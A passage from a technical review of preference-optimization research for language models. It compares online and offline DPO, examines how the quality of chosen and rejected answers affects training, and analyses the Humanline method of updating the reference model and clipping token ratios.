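They then tried to eliminate the gap. On summaries of Reddit posts, they started the policy and the reward model from the same SFT model, trained both on the same pairs, and ran offline and online DPO with identical settings. In the online runs, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post and the reward model picked the best and worst. Online training still did better, with GPT-4o as the judge. It even improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, again with no new human labels.

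### Drifting beyond the dataset

The DPO loss doesn't directly constrain answers outside the preference pairs. Starting from this fact, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that offline methods such as DPO and IPO need data with fuller coverage of the possible answers than online RLHF does. Without that coverage, the offline methods can't keep the policy close to the reference model, whereas RLHF does so with a KL penalty on the policy's own answers.

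Swamy and colleagues report that adding such a penalty to DPO does not completely close the gap, which suggests that missing coverage is not the whole problem. They also note that their online and offline runs used the same form of penalty. The second point is weaker evidence, because DPO's penalty acts on the answers in the pairs, and in the online runs those answers came from the policy itself.

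Tang and colleagues tested whether online training works because it includes more varied answers. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs, and trained an offline policy on them. Without the shuffling, this would have repeated the online run. On three of the four datasets, training on the shuffled pairs did little better than ordinary offline training. On the fourth, which consists of votes from Chatbot Arena, it came close to the online result. Shuffling the pairs only slightly did no harm.

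The order of the answers usually matters, and training on an answer seems to help most around the time the policy would write it. This is compatible with Song and colleagues' theorem, because a policy trained on the pairs in a different order changes differently during training and may drift towards answers that the online policy never wrote.

### Better writers that rank worse

Tang and colleagues also checked how well each policy ranked the pairs in the original dataset. The offline policies were 60% to 70% accurate. The online policies wrote better answers but ranked the pairs no better than guessing, with an accuracy of around 50% or below. Even among the offline policies, ranking accuracy hardly predicted win rate.

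Tang and colleagues favour the explanation that offline training teaches the policy to separate two given answers, and that any improvement in what it writes is a side effect. Online training uses the same loss, but the answers change as soon as the policy does. The policy never gets good at ranking any fixed set, but it moves probability towards the better answers among those it writes. The gap between online and offline training also remained with larger policies and with a loss closer to imitation.

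This describes the difference well but doesn't explain why a reward model trained on the old pairs is so useful for judging new answers. Swamy and colleagues argue that judging is often simpler than writing. A policy that writes a good summary has to choose every word, but the rule for recognising one may be short, and a simple rule takes fewer examples to learn. Online training first finds a simple reward and then searches only the policies that are best for simple rewards, while offline training has to search all policies. Shi and colleagues' example of a reward that depends on a few features out of many is a special case of this argument.

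Three of Swamy and colleagues' experiments bear on it:

- They nearly tripled the number of prompts in online training. Win rates barely rose, so the benefit does not come simply from having more pairs.
- They replaced the varied human-labelled data with pairs written by a single SFT model and labelled by GPT-4o. Online training still improved on offline DPO, so the reward model's advantage does not depend on diverse training data.
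- They used reward models much smaller than the policy to choose the best of several summaries. The small models chose about as well as large ones, which suggests that judging summaries really is simple.

The last result is indirect evidence, since it shows that a small model can judge summaries but not that offline DPO fails because it searches through complicated policies. Swamy and colleagues also found that explicit rewards were more accurate than implicit ones, which they attribute to the same difference in difficulty between writing and judging. Razin and colleagues instead blame the implicit reward's dependence on particular words. Tasks where writing is as easy as judging could distinguish the two explanations, because online training should lose its advantage there if Swamy and colleagues are right.

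### Good chosen answers or a clear contrast

The choice of answers also matters in offline training. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to rank five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt by quality, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model on different combinations. When the best answer was always the chosen one, the quality of the rejected answer made little difference, and AlpacaEval 2 scores stayed between 33.6 and 36.5. When the worst answer was always the rejected one, improving the chosen answer raised the score from 25.8 to 36.5.

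Better chosen answers also widen the contrast within a pair, so Pan and colleagues tested the two effects separately. Improving the chosen answers while keeping the contrast roughly the same added 7.1 to 8.7 points, compared with only 0.8 to 1.4 for widening the contrast while keeping the chosen answers the same.

Geng and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same starting model. They built 21 datasets by pairing answers from Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes and always choosing the larger model's answer. The average score on 11 benchmarks rose with the difference in quality between the paired answers, then levelled off once that difference reached about half a point on GPT-4o's five-point scale. Once the chosen answers were about as good as the trained model's own, improving them further made little difference. Choosing a 3-billion-parameter model's answers over a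 1.5-billion-parameter model's raised the average from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tulu 3 dataset, with answers from much stronger models and labels from GPT-4o, raised it to 63.0.

Geng and colleagues explain this with a simple classifier in which each model is a direction in space. The closer a model's direction is to the true one, the more often the model is right. Suppose a student is right 80% of the time and its two teachers 67% and 60%. Both teachers would mislead the student on their own. Training towards the better teacher and away from the worse one cancels part of what they have in common, and what remains points slightly towards the truth. The student improves if

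$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0 \times \text{overlap of errors}$$

where $\alpha$ measures how closely the better teacher ($c$), the worse teacher ($r$) and the student (0) match the true direction. The overlap measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's own. Here the values of $\alpha$ are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8, so the left side is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072. In a space with 10,000 dimensions, unrelated errors hardly overlap, and the right side is typically about 0.006. Training for too long can still teach the student the teachers' errors.

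Pan and colleagues' formula allows a model to write much better answers than the chosen ones, although they think it unreasonable to expect this. If the chosen and rejected answers are drawn independently, the best DPO policy has the same form as BCO's, with each reference probability multiplied by $(P/Q)^{1/\beta}$, where $P$ and $Q$ are the distributions of chosen and rejected answers.

A small but consistent difference between chosen and rejected answers can train a policy to give good answers far more often than the chosen data does. Suppose that half of the reference model's answers are good, that the rejected answers come from the reference model, and that 60% of the chosen answers are good. With $\beta$ = 1, the trained policy gives good answers 60% of the time, the same share as in the chosen data. With $\beta$ = 0.1, the odds of a good answer rise by a factor of $1.5^{10}$, or about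 58, and the policy gives good answers 98% of the time.

The two teams' results may also differ because Pan and colleagues' weaker chosen answers were among the worst available for each prompt. Geng and colleagues also found that the quality of chosen answers matters below a certain level, and some of these answers probably fell below it.

### Old answers the model would not write

Strong answers can also be bad training data. Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer answers from a 72-billion-parameter model to those from a 32- or 14-billion-parameter one. The trained model got worse, and both answers in each pair became less probable. Tang and colleagues saw something similar when they trained an offline policy on pairs from their best online policies. Its win rate stayed low, although both answers in every pair came from a much better model.

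In both cases, training lowered the probability of good answers that the model already rarely wrote. Ren and Sutherland's account of the squeezing effect predicts that training on such pairs does damage. New samples avoid this problem because the policy is likely to write them, so lowering the probability of a bad one corrects a mistake the policy actually makes. Tang and colleagues likewise found that offline training improved when the data came from a model close to the starting policy.

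But new rejected answers are not enough on their own. Suppose the chosen answers are fixed and the policy writes only the rejected ones. Early in training, DPO gives every pair about the same weight, so the average push on the rejected answers is proportional to

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

The pushes on the policy's own answers cancel out, and only imitation of the chosen answers remains. Swamy and colleagues prove this exactly for a loss that is a straight line. Pan and colleagues prove an approximate version for DPO with a small $\beta$, where a KL penalty is left over as well. Their experiment on UltraFeedback agrees:

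| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 |
| SFT on the best answers | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 |
| DPO, best answers over new ones | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 |
| DPO, best answers over the worst old ones | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 |

Imitation produced almost all of the gain on AlpacaEval 2, where the chosen answers were much better than the model's own. On the other three benchmarks, the old rejected answers worked better than the new ones. The advantage of online training in the earlier comparisons must therefore depend on the policy writing the chosen answers as well as the rejected ones, or on how the two kinds of data combine. Mixing them did help when Pan and colleagues made 10% of the data on-policy. The AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 with good chosen answers, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 with poor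 ones.

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, replaced the chosen answers in UltraFeedback with the model's own, using a reward model to pick the best of several. The resulting policy beat one trained on the original pairs in 52.7% of comparisons. After a second round with answers from the improved policy, the figure was 58.6%.

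That second round also started from a new reference model, as online training often does. This has an effect of its own. If each round reaches its best policy, and that policy becomes the next reference model, the formula for the best policy gives, after $t$ rounds,

$$\pi_t(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,t\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original reference model. Ten rounds with $\beta$ = 0.1 would therefore lead to the same policy as one round with $\beta$ = 0.01. In Kim and colleagues' simplified linear model, the policy converges on the true answer for exactly this reason, as long as the data in each round cover every possible answer. In theory, then, part of the benefit of online training could come from loosening the tie to the starting model, with no need for new answers.

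### How people misjudge probabilities

In *Humanline*, Liu and colleagues offer a psychological explanation of the online advantage, based on prospect theory's account of how people perceive probabilities. Ethayarajh and colleagues had set that account aside when they defined human-aware losses in 2024, using only the theory's account of how people value gains and losses.

In prospect theory, people give too much weight to extreme outcomes and too little to moderate ones. Consider a gamble that pays $100 with probability 0.2 and $50 with probability 0.6, and otherwise loses $100. The theory starts from the chance of doing at least this well, $a$, and distorts it:

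$$\Omega(a) = \frac{a^\gamma}{\big(a^\gamma + (1-a)^\gamma\big)^{1/\gamma}}$$

With $\gamma$ = 1, perception is accurate. Tversky and Kahneman's median value for gains was 0.61, which gives:

| Outcome | Actual probability | Chance of at least this much | Perceived chance of at least this much | Decision weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win $100 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Win $50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.35 |

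The weight of the $50 prize is the difference between the two perceived chances, 0.61 − 0.26 = 0.35. This is only a little over half the prize's actual probability, while the top prize gets more weight than its probability.

Liu and colleagues apply this to text. The outcome is an answer's log-ratio between the policy and the reference model, and people supposedly overestimate how often the model produces extremely good or bad answers. To maximise the value that people perceive, a developer should train on answers in the proportions that people perceive. Liu and colleagues prove that if the training data follow a distribution $Q$ and people's weights are $\omega$, the error in perceived value is at most

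$$\lVert v \rVert_\infty \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\omega \,\|\, Q)}$$

where $\lVert v \rVert_\infty$ is the largest value, positive or negative, that any outcome can have. If values range from −1 to 1 and the divergence is 0.02, the error is at most 0.2.

An invented example shows why new samples might do well by this measure. Suppose the policy writes an excellent answer 10% of the time. With $\gamma$ = 0.61, people perceive this as about 19%. New samples contain 10% excellent answers, 9 points below the perceived rate. An old dataset might contain 1% if it came from a weak model, which is 18 points too low, or 60% if it came from a strong one, which is 41 points too high. New samples are the closest of the three, but a dataset with 19% excellent answers would be better still. Liu and colleagues conclude that the source of the data doesn't matter as long as the proportions are right.

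The theorem shows only that a closer match guarantees a smaller error. Liu and colleagues rely on an argument like this one and an illustrative graph to claim that new samples match perception better. They did not measure how people perceive the probability of a model's answers. They assume that the distortion has the same shape as it does for money, and acknowledge that it may not. The proof also uses an inequality that requires the weights to add up to one, but prospect theory's weights need not do so when an outcome can be a gain or a loss.

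### Clipping as a limiting case

Liu and colleagues also connect the distortion to PPO's clipping, which ignores further changes in a token's probability once it has moved far enough. They start with a procedure for imitating perceived probabilities. Any one answer of normal length has a very small probability $p$, and for such values the weighting formula is close to $p^\gamma$. Since an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, its weight is approximately the product of its tokens' weights. This lets the procedure accept or reject one token at a time.

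Let $q$ be the token's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, and let $M$ be an upper limit on $q$. The procedure rejects the token if $q < MB$, where $B$ is a random number between 0 and 1. For human perception, $B$ follows a beta distribution with parameters $\gamma$ and 1. Liu and colleagues generalise the procedure by allowing any beta distribution, adding a matching test for tokens whose probability has risen too much, and keeping rejected tokens in the text while excluding them from the update.

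The procedure becomes clipping as its random thresholds approach fixed values. If $M$ = 4 and $B$ has a beta distribution with a mean of 0.2, the average threshold is 0.8. The variance of $B$ is $0.16/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the sum of the distribution's two parameters. The threshold's standard deviation is 0.8 when $k$ = 3 and 0.04 when $k$ = 1,599. As $k$ grows without limit, the threshold approaches 0.8, and the other test's threshold approaches 1.2 in the same way. In the limit, the procedure updates only tokens with ratios between 0.8 and 1.2, which is PPO's usual clipping range.

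The proof is correct, but it doesn't show that clipping reproduces a human bias. Human perception corresponds to parameters of about 0.61 and 1, which make the threshold vary widely. Clipping belongs to the same family but requires both parameters to be infinite. The proof also covers only the clipped part of the PPO loss.

### Matching online training with old answers

The theory led Liu and colleagues to propose two changes that can be made to any loss with a reference model. Every $k$ steps, they replace the reference model with the policy as it was just before the latest update. They also clip each token's probability ratio to between 0.22 and 4.48 before it enters the loss. They call the result the humanline variant of the loss.

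The experiments compared offline and online training of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO, KTO and GRPO. Offline and online runs used the same reward model to pick the best and worst answers, and trained on about the same amount of data. GPT-4.1 judged the resulting models' answers against those from GPT-4 Turbo. Each table cell gives the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate, followed by the uncorrected rate.

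| Loss | Offline | Offline, humanline | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 17.4 / 14.1 | 22.2 / 14.7 | 22.5 / 19.5 |
| DPO | 18.1 / 16.1 | 24.8 / 20.2 | 25.0 / 23.0 |
| GRPO | 15.5 / 12.6 | 25.2 / 18.1 | 25.1 / 18.8 |

After correction for length, online training scored 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as offline training, and the humanline variants closed that gap while still using old answers. Both offline DPO runs used the same learning rate, $\beta$ and limit on gradient size, so the gain came from the two humanline changes. Without the correction, KTO barely improved. Its humanline answers averaged 1,407 characters and its online answers 1,744, so much of its success depends on the correction. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, humanline DPO matched online training with the correction (67.5% against 66.5%) but was far behind without it (61.4% against 74.2%).

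Humanline GRPO also took less than a sixth as long as online GRPO, but the online run did not train and generate new answers at the same time, which large systems often do. The abstract of the version published at ICLR 2026 leaves out the speed claim.

### Freeing the policy from its starting point

Replacing the reference model accounts for most of the improvement, and clipping accounts for the rest. Liu and colleagues found that without replacing the reference model, the results were as poor as with ordinary offline training.

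This has a simpler explanation than perception. With a frozen reference model, a pair's margin grows during training, and DPO gives the pair less weight. Suppose each step raises the log-probability of chosen answers by 1 and lowers that of rejected answers by 1. With $\beta$ = 0.1, the margin after 20 steps is 4, and the weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.02. If the reference model is always one step behind, the margin stays at 0.2 and the weight at 0.45, so the policy keeps learning. Clipping then prevents any single token from changing too much in one step. Together, clipping and the moving reference model limit how far the policy moves in each step but not over the whole of training, which is how PPO has long kept training stable.

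If this explanation is right, the shape of the value function should hardly matter, because rewards stay close to zero, where any smooth curve is nearly straight. Humanline DPO and GRPO score similarly, which is consistent with this, though KTO scores somewhat lower.

The comparison is also confounded, because online DPO and KTO got a new reference model after every 1,024 prompts, while the ordinary offline runs kept the original one. The gap that the humanline variants closed was therefore not due to new answers alone. Liu and colleagues kept $\beta$ at 0.1 for every version of DPO, whereas Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best DPO results on a similar model with 0.003. Since repeatedly updating the reference model acts like lowering $\beta$, offline DPO with a much lower $\beta$ might have closed part of the gap by itself.

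Liu and colleagues report that an earlier method of updating the reference model did much worse. That method copies the policy after an update instead of before it, and they made the copy every 1,024 steps. But one pass through their 10,000 pairs takes only about 313 steps, so unless "steps" means examples, the reference model hardly changed. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the exact timing of the copy matters.

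The source of the answers still mattered. In the main experiment, the old answers came from a separate copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model Liu and colleagues were training. Llama did about as well with answers from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. But for the larger Gemma, humanline DPO reached 67.5% with answers from the smaller Gemma and 56.3% with answers from Llama. Liu and colleagues also divided one dataset into quarters by how probable the answers were under the starting model. Training on the least probable quarter, where the average token had a probability of roughly 36% to 70%, gave significantly worse results. They attribute this to more frequent clipping, but we would also expect it from the squeezing effect.

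In a final experiment, Liu and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with a program checking the answers. They sampled new solutions either at every step or 64 times less often, in batches 64 times as large. Rarer sampling made ordinary GRPO significantly worse. Humanline GRPO with rare sampling matched fully online training within 1,000 steps, and after 1,600 steps both solved 59.3% of the MATH-500 problems. Updating the reference model at every step made training collapse, so they updated it every 12 to 24 steps. They suggest that perception might still play a part because the model reasons in human language. Stability seems a more likely reason, since the reward depended only on correctness and format. The solutions were also never very old, since the model had written all of them itself at most 64 steps earlier.
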